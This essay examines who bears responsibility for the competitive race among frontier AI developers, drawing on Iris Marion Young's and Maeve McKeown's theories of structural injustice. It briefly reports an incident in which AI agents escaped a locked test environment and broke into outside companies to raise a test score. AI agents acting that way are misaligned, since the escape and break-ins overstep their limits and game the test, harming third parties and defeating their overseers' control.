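# Responsibility for the Competitive Race in Frontier AI Development

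## What is the frontier AI race, and what does it mean to be responsible for it?

The frontier AI race is the competition among a handful of companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. "Frontier" means at or near the highest capability of the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The leaders of several of these companies believe both that the technology could do enormous harm if they build it too fast and that none of them can risk slowing down while the others carry on. If they are right, something has gone wrong, but no single company is obviously to blame for it. Political philosophers have debated roughly similar situations for about twenty years, mostly in discussions of sweatshops and homelessness.

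### The companies and the groups around them

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini through its laboratory Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI also train frontier models. Leaders of all five and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Chinese developers are some months behind, and many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them.

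These companies depend on others. Nvidia and AMD design the chips that models run on. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the data centres, which makes Google both a supplier and a developer. Executives from AMD and Microsoft, along with Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, attended the same White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Investors pay for the chips and the buildings. In July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* put the share of the American stock market that depends on the AI story at roughly 40 per cent, which means many people with pensions have a stake in the race without having chosen one.

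Employees have some influence because the companies compete for them. In summer 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asked for tools for a coordinated slowdown of the field. Users, from individuals to large firms, supply the revenue.

The role of governments is harder to classify because they could set rules for the race but also want to win it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgments of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as a race among AI developers "or state-like actors" for strategic or economic advantage. Under that definition, the US and Chinese governments are competitors as well as potential regulators.

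### How a race dynamic works

A race dynamic is competition in which each developer's speed gives the others a reason to go faster or spend less on safety. Many industries are competitive without this dynamic. It requires a reward for being first, a rival close behind, safety work that takes time, and a developer that cuts this work, leading its rival to go faster or cut safety work too.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) define a technological race as a competition to develop a technology in which the largest prize goes to the first company. For frontier models, much of the prize is the chance to recover training costs. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy quoted by Willison (2026), points out that a developer recoups a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after release. Competitors then catch up and margins shrink,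 so every week of delay shortens the period of higher margins. Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, note that being first is not always an advantage. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle, and in some markets they do better than the pioneer. Where being first brings little reward, companies have little reason to skimp on safety for the sake of speed. They also say that a race doesn't need a finishing line, because a permanent contest to stay ahead creates the same pressure as long as the gap between companies is small.

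According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company could spend a year on testing and still come first if it had a five-year lead, but not if its lead were three months.

Anthropic's recent conduct gives an idea of how much safety work slows a developer down. The company delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. It also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on the next one, and it has moved more than 100 staff from building capabilities to safety and related work, according to La Nación's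 *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Six weeks is a large fraction of a lead that lasts a few months. OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman similarly complain in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that pausing the company's own work put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Suppose one developer shortens its testing from eight weeks to four. Its expected place in the race improves and everybody else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to shorten their own testing. Once they have all done so, the order is about the same as before, but every model on the market has had half the testing. Askell and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom on safety. Safety testing is also the part of the process that outsiders, and even competitors, find hardest to observe. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI makes its safety decisions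 without knowing what standards its rivals apply. A developer that only suspects a rival of cutting its testing can therefore cut its own, with the same effect as if the rival had actually done so. Formal models of the race reproduce this pattern under some assumptions, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports it among players in a laboratory game.

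A race to the bottom is one kind of collective action problem, a situation in which each party does what suits it and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. A mild example is a concert where the front rows stand up to see better, so the rows behind have to stand too. Soon everyone has the same view as before but is less comfortable. They would all be better off if everyone sat, but a person who sits down alone sees nothing and can't make the others sit by doing so.

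A collective action problem is not wrong in itself, and it can benefit everyone outside it. When shops fight a price war, the shops suffer and their customers gain, which is one reason antitrust law forbids companies to agree on prices. Altman and Brockman defend competition in AI on similar grounds, as a source of progress and choice and a check on the concentration of power. Pollution, by contrast, harms people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues put a race on safety in the same class as pollution if it leaves models both less safe than would be best for society and less safe than the companies themselves would like.

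The second condition matters because a developer that is content to impose risk on others is not trapped. The companies' account of themselves as trapped is true only if they would choose more caution in a world where their rivals did too.

The problem could be solved without ending the competition. Drug companies also gain by getting to market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety that drug companies must meet. AI developers could agree to a minimum standard of testing, or be required to meet one, and still compete on everything else.

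### Kinds of responsibility

One incident can illustrate the different senses of "responsible". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on the cybersecurity test OpenAI was running.

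Causal responsibility concerns what brought an event about. The agents' actions, OpenAI's decision to run the test, and the flaw in the environment that let the agents out all caused the break-ins. Competition may also have been a cause, but showing this would require evidence that OpenAI would have built a stronger enclosure, or run the test later, if no rival had been a few months behind. Someone can cause harm without being at fault. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion but may well deserve no blame.

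Legal responsibility depends on the law of a particular place, and it can be narrower or wider than moral fault. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) gives examples of both from English law. A guest who carelessly knocks over a vase may deserve blame but has committed no crime, because criminal damage requires intention or recklessness. Someone who lets a pollutant into controlled water commits an offence even if he could not reasonably have known he was doing it. Similarly, OpenAI might have been careless without breaking any law. Under a strict enough statute, it might be liable for the break-ins even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

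On the common analysis that Duff sets out, moral responsibility requires control and knowledge. OpenAI had a good deal of control, since it built the enclosure and chose when to run the test. Its knowledge is more open to dispute. Three months earlier, Anthropic had revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly twenty years. After that, any frontier developer had some reason to expect that a model with such skills might break out of its enclosure. But a model finding flaws in other people's software still differs from a group of agents attacking strangers for a test score, and reasonable people could disagree about how much OpenAI should have foreseen.

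Duff also divides holding someone responsible into two stages. A person is first answerable, meaning they owe an explanation, and becomes liable, meaning they deserve blame, if that explanation falls short. A driver who hits a parked car is immediately answerable to its owner, but may escape blame by showing that a child had run into the road. This distinction helps interpret what AI companies say about competition. "Our rivals would not have waited" explains the company's action rather than denying it. The company may offer this explanation as a justification (going ahead was the best thing to do in the circumstances) or as an excuse (there was no real choice), and either may turn out to be good or bad.

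All of this looks back. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and possibly to blame, for what has happened, as a captain is for a shipwreck. Forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to help change a situation, whether or not one is to blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* draws much the same line between retrospective and prospective responsibility, and illustrates the prospective kind with a parent's duty to care for a child. (Some philosophers also use "forward-looking" for the theory that blame is justified by its good effects on future behaviour. That is a separate idea.)

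In the July case, the backward-looking question is whether OpenAI was at fault for the break-ins. The forward-looking question is who should now make sure nothing similar happens again, and the answer may well include companies that had no part in the incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to them. He gives Google and Meta a duty without accusing them of breaking into Hugging Face. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young built her theory of structural injustice around duties of this kind.

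### Why the question is hard

Each party can say that another is responsible. On 30 November 2026, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules, arguing that only a law can make every company comply, and Altman and Brockman called for shared limits the same day. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, replied that Amodei's plan was regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large companies can afford. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first such appeal.

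The administration had already handed responsibility for safety back to the companies. The White House accord of September, reprinted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. American developers and policymakers also fear that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rules out stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first.

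Each of these replies has some truth to it. A company that limits itself while others don't does lose ground, rules can shut out small firms, and Congress cannot legislate for China. Sharma and Monalisa observe in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that each actor can regard itself as responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible.

Yet the developers under competitive pressure also help create it, even when they cite it as their excuse. Anthropic's strategy is to stay near the front so that others will copy its safety practices, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes further, arguing that a company that races to lead on safety induces others to race as well.

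The other difficulty is that much of the harm has not happened. The July break-ins injured nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei himself says. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast may be wrong, and Amodei runs one of the competitors and is campaigning for a law. Backward-looking responsibility normally starts from a loss that someone has suffered, but here most of the loss is only possible. Waiting for the loss to occur is a poor plan if it would be very large. Askell and colleagues note that liability works badly for catastrophes, since a company cannot pay out more than it has. A forward-looking duty can apply before any loss occurs, but it requires people to agree that the danger is real enough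 to act on, and some of those who would have to act disagree.

Two questions remain. The first is whether the race is a structural injustice, meaning that social structures, rather than a single wrongdoer, cause the oppression or domination of social groups. The second is which developers, governments, investors or suppliers could change it. These questions are hard to separate, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) considers them together for a smaller contest, the competition for top scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that rank AI models. It draws on the political philosopher Maeve McKeown, who sorts structural injustices partly by whether powerful agents could remedy them. No single actor created the benchmark contest, and mostly well-meaning people keep it going by following the ordinary norms of their field. The paper still classes the contest's injustices as avoidable, because some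 of those involved have the power to change the arrangement and have not used it. Reaching the same conclusion about the frontier race would take much more evidence, since changing how a field scores its tests is a much smaller task than slowing down an industry on which so much of the stock market now depends.

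## When is an injustice structural and not one person's wrongdoing?

Iris Marion Young's book on structural injustice, *Responsibility for Justice*, was unfinished when she died in 2006 and came out in 2011. She wanted to explain how a situation can be unjust, and not merely unfortunate, when nearly everyone involved has behaved acceptably. Her main example is a fictional tenant called Sandy.

### Sandy's search for a flat

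Young's *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought her run-down building in the city and plans to turn it into condominiums. At first she sees this as an opportunity, because her rent is too high and she spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus. But most of the housing near the mall is family houses, and the few flats are very expensive. The suburban flats she could afford are mostly on the other side of the city, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She uses her savings for a down payment on a car so that she can live further from work, and after two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive away. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent. She can't pay it because she spent her savings on the car,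 and she now faces homelessness.

*State Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) retells Young's example of Sandy, who struggles to find a flat she can afford. Everyone Sandy meets obeys the law and treats her decently. The letting agent is kind, and the deposit is standard. Young doesn't blame Sandy, who has a steady job and plays by the rules, and she doesn't put the problem down to bad luck either. Sandy's trouble comes from the normal working of property markets, planning and finance, since a prosperous city that leaves housing to the market will predictably have too few cheap flats.

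Sandy's story does include some individual wrongdoing. Her building was falling apart, and Young thinks landlords who neglect their buildings deserve blame. In the book's version, Sandy also meets some discrimination as a single mother, as Risse (2011) notes in a review of *Responsibility for Justice*. But a well-kept building and fair-minded landlords would not have given her a flat she could afford near her job, and Young wants to explain why she couldn't find one.

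Her explanation relies on four features of social structures. One is that people occupy positions that stand in definite relations to each other. Sandy rents on a low wage, while others own apartment blocks or run the zoning board. These people have more options than Sandy, though they face constraints too.

Structures also last only as long as people keep acting within them. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because most people think suburbs are more comfortable. When enough people act on that belief, they make it true, because the suburbs get better schools and shops while city neighbourhoods lose residents and money. Sandy's own preference also slightly raises the rents she can't afford.

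Past decisions also leave physical traces. Today's commuters have to live around the motorways and railway lines that past planners laid out. Finally, many people acting for their own reasons produce results that none of them intended. Young professionals who want to live in the city centre give investors a reason to finance condominiums, and tenants like Sandy have to move, though presumably no one wanted that. These features reinforce one another, which makes such arrangements hard to change.

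Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, calls a bad result of this kind an injustice only when institutions and ordinary conduct together put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. Other people must at the same time gain the power to dominate or an abundance of resources. Domination is a lasting relation in which one group can repeatedly exercise power over another to that group's detriment. Oppression is broader. The philosopher Ann Cudd, whose account Marin (2024) summarizes in *Structural Responsibility*, defines it as a harm that social groups suffer because unjustifiably coercive institutional practices privilege other groups. Sandy may be oppressed in roughly this sense even if no landlord dominates her.

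On Young's account, a competitive industry is structurally unjust only if its normal conduct exposes a group of people to domination or deprivation, so its own members' misery is not enough. Whether such a group exists in the case of AI is disputed.

### The liability model and the social connection model

Young's example of a structurally unjust industry is clothing. The workers who sew for Western brands are mostly women and girls, some as young as 13, and in peak season they commonly work ten to sixteen hours a day in hot rooms with blocked exits. Their wages are often less than 6 per cent of the retail price. The American retailer J.C. Penney buys from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, usually through importers, exporters and layers of subcontractors.

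The factory owners tell their critics that competitors constantly undercut them, that they are close to insolvency, and that they would lose their orders if they paid more or put in ventilation. Young thinks this is often plausible, though she adds that owners who break labour law should still face punishment. This defence is weaker for the big retailers higher up the chain, which usually make handsome profits. The standard remedy is a legal minimum for every employer, like the safety rules for drug companies. But some poor states are in much the same position as the factories, because they compete with each other for investment, and some have set up export zones where taxes and ordinary regulations do not apply.

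Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. One looks for the agent whose conduct caused the harm, checks that they acted voluntarily and with adequate knowledge, and then blames them, punishes them or demands compensation. She also includes strict liability, which requires no fault. Young thinks that any legal system needs this model but that it isn't enough for assigning responsibility in the clothing industry. Her alternative is the social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it.

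Finding one party guilty tends to clear the others under the liability model, but not under the social connection model. Under the latter, even if a court convicts the thugs who beat up a union organizer, the brands that sell the clothes still bear some responsibility. Under the liability model, wrongdoing is also a departure from acceptable normal practices. Young thinks the clothing industry's normal practices are themselves the problem, including its fashion seasons and advertising budgets that far exceed what companies spend on working conditions. Liability usually concerns a past event, such as an oil spill, whereas sweatshops continue to operate. Activists rarely demand that a bad factory close, because two more are likely to open elsewhere.

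The remaining differences concern what people have to do. Each participant is personally but only partly responsible, since no one can isolate what each contributed. No one can fulfill this responsibility alone. A shopper who boycotts every suspect shirt changes nothing for the people who make them, so her responsibility is to join with others, often by pressing a government to act.

Young had a practical reason for separating responsibility from blame. She argued that people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, and that in a structural injustice they will always find someone, because others are involved too. In *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Barry and Ferracioli doubt that campaigns work this way. The anti-sweatshop movement blamed Nike by name, and they think this made ordinary customers more willing to act. I don't expect either effect to hold everywhere,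 and neither side offers much evidence beyond examples.

### Who should do how much

When a responsibility falls on millions of people, it could easily lead none of them to act. Young therefore gave each agent four things to consider: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. The 2003 lecture lists the first three along with connection, which is what makes someone responsible. Collective ability appears in the book.

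Power means influence over the process that produces the injustice. An organization that can't respond to every injustice it contributes to should concentrate on those where it has the most influence. In housing, officials, large property owners and financiers have the most influence.

Privileged people often have power, but not always. A well-off home buyer benefits from the housing market but has almost no say in how it works. Young argues that such people still have a special responsibility, because they can adapt to change without serious hardship.

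Young also gives victims a share of the responsibility, because they have the most to gain from change. She thinks they should often lead, since they know best how a proposed remedy would affect them. The people with the most power often have an interest in keeping things as they are, so Young concludes that those with less power have to press them.

Collective ability is the ability to draw on existing organizations. Marin recounts Young's example of American students who campaigned against sweatshops around 2000. They worked through their universities, which buy and license clothing in bulk and so have far more influence over the trade than any single customer.

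Young didn't offer a formula for combining the four grounds, and she wasn't quite consistent about what they measure. In the 2005 article, she uses power to distinguish degrees of responsibility. In the later book, she resists the idea that people bear different degrees of responsibility at all, in a passage quoted by Jude Browne, a political theorist at Cambridge, in Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024). The four grounds are probably best read as advice about where to put one's effort, and they are not much help if two firms disagree about which of them should bear the larger burden.

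### Does a neglected duty turn into fault?

The best-known objection to Young is in Martha Nussbaum's foreword to Young's own book. Nussbaum argues that if someone ought to take up a responsibility and doesn't, then once the time for doing so has passed, that person has done something wrong. Young denied this, holding that people who neglect their political responsibility fail in it but "should not be blamed". The philosopher David Estlund, in a 2020 draft of *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, is inclined to side with Nussbaum.

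Barry and Ferracioli describe what follows if Young is right. Suppose companies and consumers do nothing about sweatshops for twenty years, and millions of workers suffer as a result. If nobody is at fault, those who did nothing owe no more than those who tried to help. A country that wasted its money on its army could ask more prudent countries to pay for improving its factories, because those countries now have more capacity to pay. And people who expect not to be held to account later have less reason to act today. If Young instead holds people to account for the twenty years, her view moves much closer to the liability model.

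Browne replies on Young's behalf with the example of a woman who rents a home in London because she has to live near her job. Her rent adds slightly to the pressure that prices other people out. She could campaign for affordable housing, and it would be good if she did. But what she buys and where she works also connect her to thousands of other injustices. Browne argues that politics becomes impossible if she is at fault for each one she fails to fight. Browne prefers to call the responsibility imperfect, borrowing from a remark by the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman and from Amartya Sen's work on human rights. An imperfect duty leaves people to judge where they can make a difference, and they do not fail in it merely by leaving some things undone.

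This seems right about the tenant, but I don't think it answers the objection. A person with an imperfect duty to give to charity may choose the charity, but still neglects the duty by never giving. The argument from numbers also excuses some agents much more than others. A clothing company has lawyers, buyers and lobbyists, and it affects the world mostly through one industry, so it can't plausibly say that the number of other injustices kept it from considering those in clothing.

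Other philosophers assign blame differently. According to Marin, Catherine Lu holds that every contributor who fails to act is blameworthy, while Alasia Nuti blames powerful agents such as states but not ordinary individuals, who contribute almost nothing. Nuti's position seems the most defensible of the three, and it treats large companies more like states than like shoppers.

Nussbaum's argument makes timing important in a competitive industry. A firm may at first only share in a structural problem. But if its competitors later offer to adopt a common safety standard and it refuses, others can say what it should have done and when. Each chance it passes up makes it harder to believe that nobody is to blame.

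### Injustice that nobody can trace

Young wrote that one usually can't trace which actions by which people cause which parts of a structural injustice. Browne makes this a condition, defining an injustice as structural only if no one can trace it to particular agents. She admits that this is stricter than anything in Young. Her definition excludes human trafficking, which the bioethicists Madison Powers and Ruth Faden count as structural, because traffickers are identifiable wrongdoers. It leaves the effects of what Browne calls structural actions, which are legitimate in themselves, such as renting a flat or commuting to work.

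The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni offers a case meant to show that even these cases belong under liability. Fifty million people each have a switch that turns on their house lights and also sends a minute current through a man strapped to a torture machine. No single switch makes a difference he could feel, but together they cause him agony. The people know about the connection and could stop the torture by organizing to rewire the network. Sangiovanni thinks their indifference wrongs the man.

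Browne answers that torture is nothing like the ordinary background of daily life, and that the wires make the connection perfectly traceable. The first answer is weaker, since few acts are more ordinary than turning on a light. When someone is priced out of London, however, the harm can't be traced to any particular person.

How much harm can't be traced to particular people also depends on what counts as a cause. Barry and Ferracioli think Young's test is too strict because it asks whether the harm would have happened without a given person's action. Suppose two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires join. The house would have burned down even if one of them had not lit a fire, yet both are liable. Under a looser test, many contributors to a shared harm could be held liable.

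Browne also proposes that a structural injustice can become, in part, a matter of fault. Fifty years ago, she argues, people could not have known how their everyday conduct was altering the climate. Scientists then worked out the connections. People now morally disapprove of some of that conduct, and governments have banned some of it, such as certain uses of plastic. Browne accepts that some injustices may never change in this way, and thinks people should try to remedy those without waiting to find a culprit.

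Browne's definition is hard for an industry to meet. A trade with tens of thousands of subcontractors might meet it, but in an industry with only a few large firms, an investigator with access to their records could probably trace much of the harm. The frontier AI race, with its handful of developers, looks more like the second case, although even there it can be hard to establish how one company affected another's decisions. But McKeown, Browne's co-editor, counts some injustices as structural even when they can be traced.

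### Can there be an injustice without a culprit?

In 1971 the *New York Times* reported that Catholic bishops wanted to count "structural" injustice as a kind of sin. Pope John Paul II later agreed that social structures could be sinful, but insisted that the sin always ultimately belonged to individuals. Estlund uses this history to introduce what he calls the culprit problem, the question of how something can be wrong if nobody did wrong.

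He thinks it matters whether Sandy's situation is wrong or only bad, because people who are wronged are entitled to resent it. A person may get angry at a stone after stubbing a toe, but the stone has not wronged them. Anyone who believes in structural injustice therefore has three options. They can find individual fault behind it, explain how resentment can be warranted when nobody is at fault, or concede that the situation is bad but not wrong.

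The second option faces what Estlund calls the hurricane problem. If a storm destroyed the cheap housing near Sandy's mall and left her with the same need and lack of options as the property market did, she would have no one to resent. If a storm could produce the same social arrangement, the arrangement by itself can't be what makes resentment appropriate.

Young's partial answer was that Sandy's case differs from bad luck because its causes are social. She also saw a structure as a process that people keep going, unlike a storm. But she still needs to explain why a harm that people cause innocently should warrant more resentment than one caused by the wind, and I don't think she ever quite does. Reiman made a related complaint, that Young gives no argument for calling Sandy's plight an injustice rather than a misfortune that decent people should help with.

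Estlund thinks individual fault accounts for more of the injustice than Young allowed. Young cleared the landlord and the agent but said much less about lawmakers, lobbyists and voters. People can be at fault for what they fail to do, and for carelessness as well as malice. They can also be at fault for harm that occurs after they die. If a builder ignores the safety code and the building collapses decades later, he has wronged the people inside. Housing policy may contain many such old wrongs. Barry and Ferracioli say that politicians' bad choices largely explain Sandy's situation.

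Estlund leaves open that some injustices are purely structural, meaning that no amount of searching would explain them by fault. But on his argument, showing that an industry's injustice is of this kind takes more than interviewing a few executives and finding them well-meaning. One would also have to look for regulators who ignored warnings, lobbyists who weakened a law, and founders who set the terms of competition years earlier. If the search turns up enough of them, the wrong is theirs, though the industry may still be unjust and its structure will still matter for deciding what to change.

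### Changing a structure from inside it

Mara Marin, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, thinks this whole debate has the wrong starting point. Young holds people responsible because their actions help cause the injustice, but Marin bases their responsibility on their power to change it. She thinks this power comes from the position the structure gives them.

Marin objects that Young leaves structure out of her account just when people are supposed to act. In Young's account, they act as citizens who persuade and organize, which they could do from any position. In Marin's reading of the student campaign, the students were persuasive partly because the public saw college students as respectable, knowledgeable people who deserved a hearing. They owed that standing to the same unequal world they were trying to change.

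Marin also emphasizes that an action's meaning depends on how others interpret it. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, she discusses Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955. Most white Southerners thought Parks had broken the rules, while supporters of civil rights thought she had applied the principle of equality to a bus seat. Marin argues that the refusal succeeded as resistance because a public that shared the supporters' interpretation formed around it. Parks could refuse in that way only because she was in the position segregation had assigned to her.

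On this view, privilege is a poor guide to responsibility, since benefiting from an arrangement does not by itself make anyone better able to change it. The privileged and the disadvantaged are both responsible because each can refuse some of what their position requires. Marin thinks they need to refuse together, since one person's contribution is negligible.

Applying Marin's test to an industry means describing what each position allows its occupant to do. Garment workers can stop work, a retailer can write wages into its contracts, and an engineer can refuse an assignment. A company that says competition has left it powerless would have to show that its market position gives it no comparable options, even if it acts with others. Large firms will find that difficult, because customers, suppliers and governments pay attention to what they do. Marin's theory is less helpful in accounting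 for what an actor loses by refusing. If a subcontractor close to bankruptcy raises wages alone, the buyer can move the order to another factory, and the structure continues without the subcontractor.

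## What separates pure, avoidable and deliberate structural injustice?

The retailer that places the orders has much more power to change things than a subcontractor close to bankruptcy. Maeve McKeown thinks Young paid too little attention to this difference. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, she revises Young's theory to account for power. She distinguishes three types of structural injustice where Young had one, and she blames some of the agents Young had excused.

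### Archer's cycle

McKeown starts with Young's claim, taken from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, that social structures exist only while people act within them. Giddens compared social structure to a language. English survives because people keep speaking it, even though they don't speak it in order to preserve its grammar. McKeown thinks this account leaves out the power some people hold before they interact with others. A company's rules give a boss the power to fire an employee before the two have exchanged a word, and the employee behaves accordingly. Sandy's landlord likewise owned the building, with the state ready to enforce his rights, before she moved in.

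McKeown prefers the critical realism of another sociologist, Margaret Archer, who treats structures and people as separate things that affect each other over time. On this view a structure has effects of its own, much as water puts out fires although hydrogen and oxygen don't. Archer describes change as a cycle. At time T1, people inherit a structure that earlier generations made, and with it their positions, resources and interests. Between T2 and T3 they act, some to keep the structure and others to change it. By T4 their combined actions have modified the structure, and the next cycle starts from there.

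The result at T4 is often something nobody wanted, because the groups involved fight and make concessions. Tenants might campaign for a rent cap, for example, and landlords might win an exemption for new buildings. The city then has two housing markets, which neither side asked for, and the next generation of tenants has to live with them.

Archer's cycle also helps explain why people often keep a bad structure going. Sandy has a long-term interest in stronger rights for tenants, but she needs a flat now, so it suits her to look undemanding, and campaigning could earn her a bad reference. A landlord who charges less than the market rate gives up income. The structure doesn't force either of them to do anything, but it means that some choices would leave them worse off. People can still act against their interests. For example, a landlord could argue for tenants inside a landlords' association.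 When someone in a privileged position claims to have had no choice, they may mean only that the alternative would have left them worse off.

In her review of Browne and McKeown, Tamara Jugov, a philosopher at the Technical University of Dresden, doubts that Giddens's theory merges structures with people's actions as completely as McKeown says. She points out that Young also thought structures make some choices harder than others. Jugov may well be right, but McKeown's typology depends little on this, because only some agents can change a structure, whichever sociological theory is correct.

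### Social alignments and elbow room

Archer doesn't analyse power, so McKeown adds the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg's account of it. Wartenberg's example is a teacher who grades a student. The student behaves in class because a bad grade could mean punishment at home or rejection by a college, and the teacher doesn't have to threaten anything. But those consequences depend on parents, universities and employers. If they all stopped paying attention to grades, the teacher would lose this power over the student. A powerful agent gets its power from the cooperation of surrounding agents like these, which Wartenberg calls a social alignment.

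The alignment restricts the teacher too. Parents who pay fees expect good grades, universities expect the grades to be reliable, and the school checks the teacher's marking. A person can therefore be powerful in one relationship and weak in another.

Courts and police support landlords in a similar way. Most tenants pay their rent without being threatened, because they know the landlord could evict them. Wartenberg would call this relationship between landlords and tenants as groups domination, and landlords have a reason to preserve it because it brings in rent.

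Wartenberg thinks the weaker party can always look for ways to contest this power, because it depends on other people's cooperation. Tenants can try to persuade legislators to stop backing landlords. They can also build a countering alignment, as workers do when they form a union that will strike if the employer mistreats one of them. An alternative alignment gives people another source for whatever the powerful agent controls. Plentiful public housing would give tenants one, so eviction would no longer threaten them with homelessness.

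McKeown borrows the term "elbow room" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to describe an agent's freedom to act differently within the constraints of its position. She argues that powerful agents have more elbow room because they have more resources, and that their actions are more likely to change the structure. A company that owns a thousand flats can probably skip a rent increase, and other landlords in the city may notice. A retired couple with one mortgaged flat may need the money, and their restraint would not affect the market.

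A powerful agent isn't always free to act differently. If a teacher gave every student top marks, universities would soon ignore the marks. Large organizations can similarly depend on backers who would abandon them for behaving differently. How much freedom an agent has depends on who supports it and what those supporters would do if it changed course.

### The three types

In all three of McKeown's types, social structures result in the oppression or domination of some social groups. The injustice is pure if it is unintended and unforeseeable and no agents can remedy it, so ending it would take wholesale social change. It is avoidable if the unjust outcomes are foreseeable and agents who could remedy them fail to do so. It is deliberate if powerful agents intend the unjust outcomes because they benefit from them, and keep the injustice going when they could remedy it. McKeown doesn't list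 foreseeability as a condition of the deliberate type, but anyone who intends an outcome presumably foresees it.

| Type | Foreseeable? | Can agents remedy it? | Do powerful agents keep it going for gain? | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | No | No | No | Climate change, possibly |
| Avoidable | Yes | Yes | No | Housing deprivation |
| Deliberate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sweatshops |

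Multinational clothing companies want cheap labour because it protects their profits and market position. McKeown argues that besides taking advantage of existing conditions, they lobby, set the industry's standards themselves, adopt lax codes of social responsibility and manipulate consumers. The groups aligned with them include the states that host their headquarters and factories, financial institutions, business lobbies and shoppers. McKeown thinks any one of these groups could do something to improve workers' rights, but that they mostly don't.

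McKeown's example of an avoidable injustice is housing, and her book *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024) adds poverty, according to a review by Ilha (2025). She is much less sure that any injustice is pure. Climate change is a candidate because tackling it arguably means replacing an economic system that depends on growth, which would take everyone's cooperation. But she also says that states and multinationals could clearly do a lot more about it, and that they may deserve blame if they have prolonged the use of fossil fuels for their own gain. On her account, what Young presented as the normal form of structural injustice may have no real examples.

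### What follows for blame

McKeown keeps Young's view that ordinary people share responsibility for structural injustice without being to blame for it. When the injustice is pure, she applies this view to everyone. But she thinks agents who could remedy an injustice and don't, or who perpetuate it on purpose, also bear moral responsibility.

Ilha recounts McKeown's example of Nadia, a recent graduate who needs clothes for a job interview and has to buy them from a cheap shop supplied by sweatshops. McKeown asks whether Nadia knew about the sweatshops and whether she had a viable alternative. Nadia needs a job to live and can't go to the interview in an old, torn dress, so McKeown doesn't blame her. This defence depends on Nadia having almost no choice, so a multinational brand could not easily use it.

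McKeown blames companies themselves as well as the people who run them, so the blame can outlast those people. One of her cases is Lloyd's of London, which decided in 2020 to apologize and pay reparations for its involvement in the slave trade.

McKeown's view partly answers Nussbaum's objection that people who neglect a responsibility must eventually be at fault, because she faults powerful agents who pass up chances to act. But she excuses ordinary people who don't take up their political responsibility, because she thinks people have to learn how to do so. That excuse is plausible for a beginner, but less so for someone who has known about an injustice for thirty years and never tried to learn.

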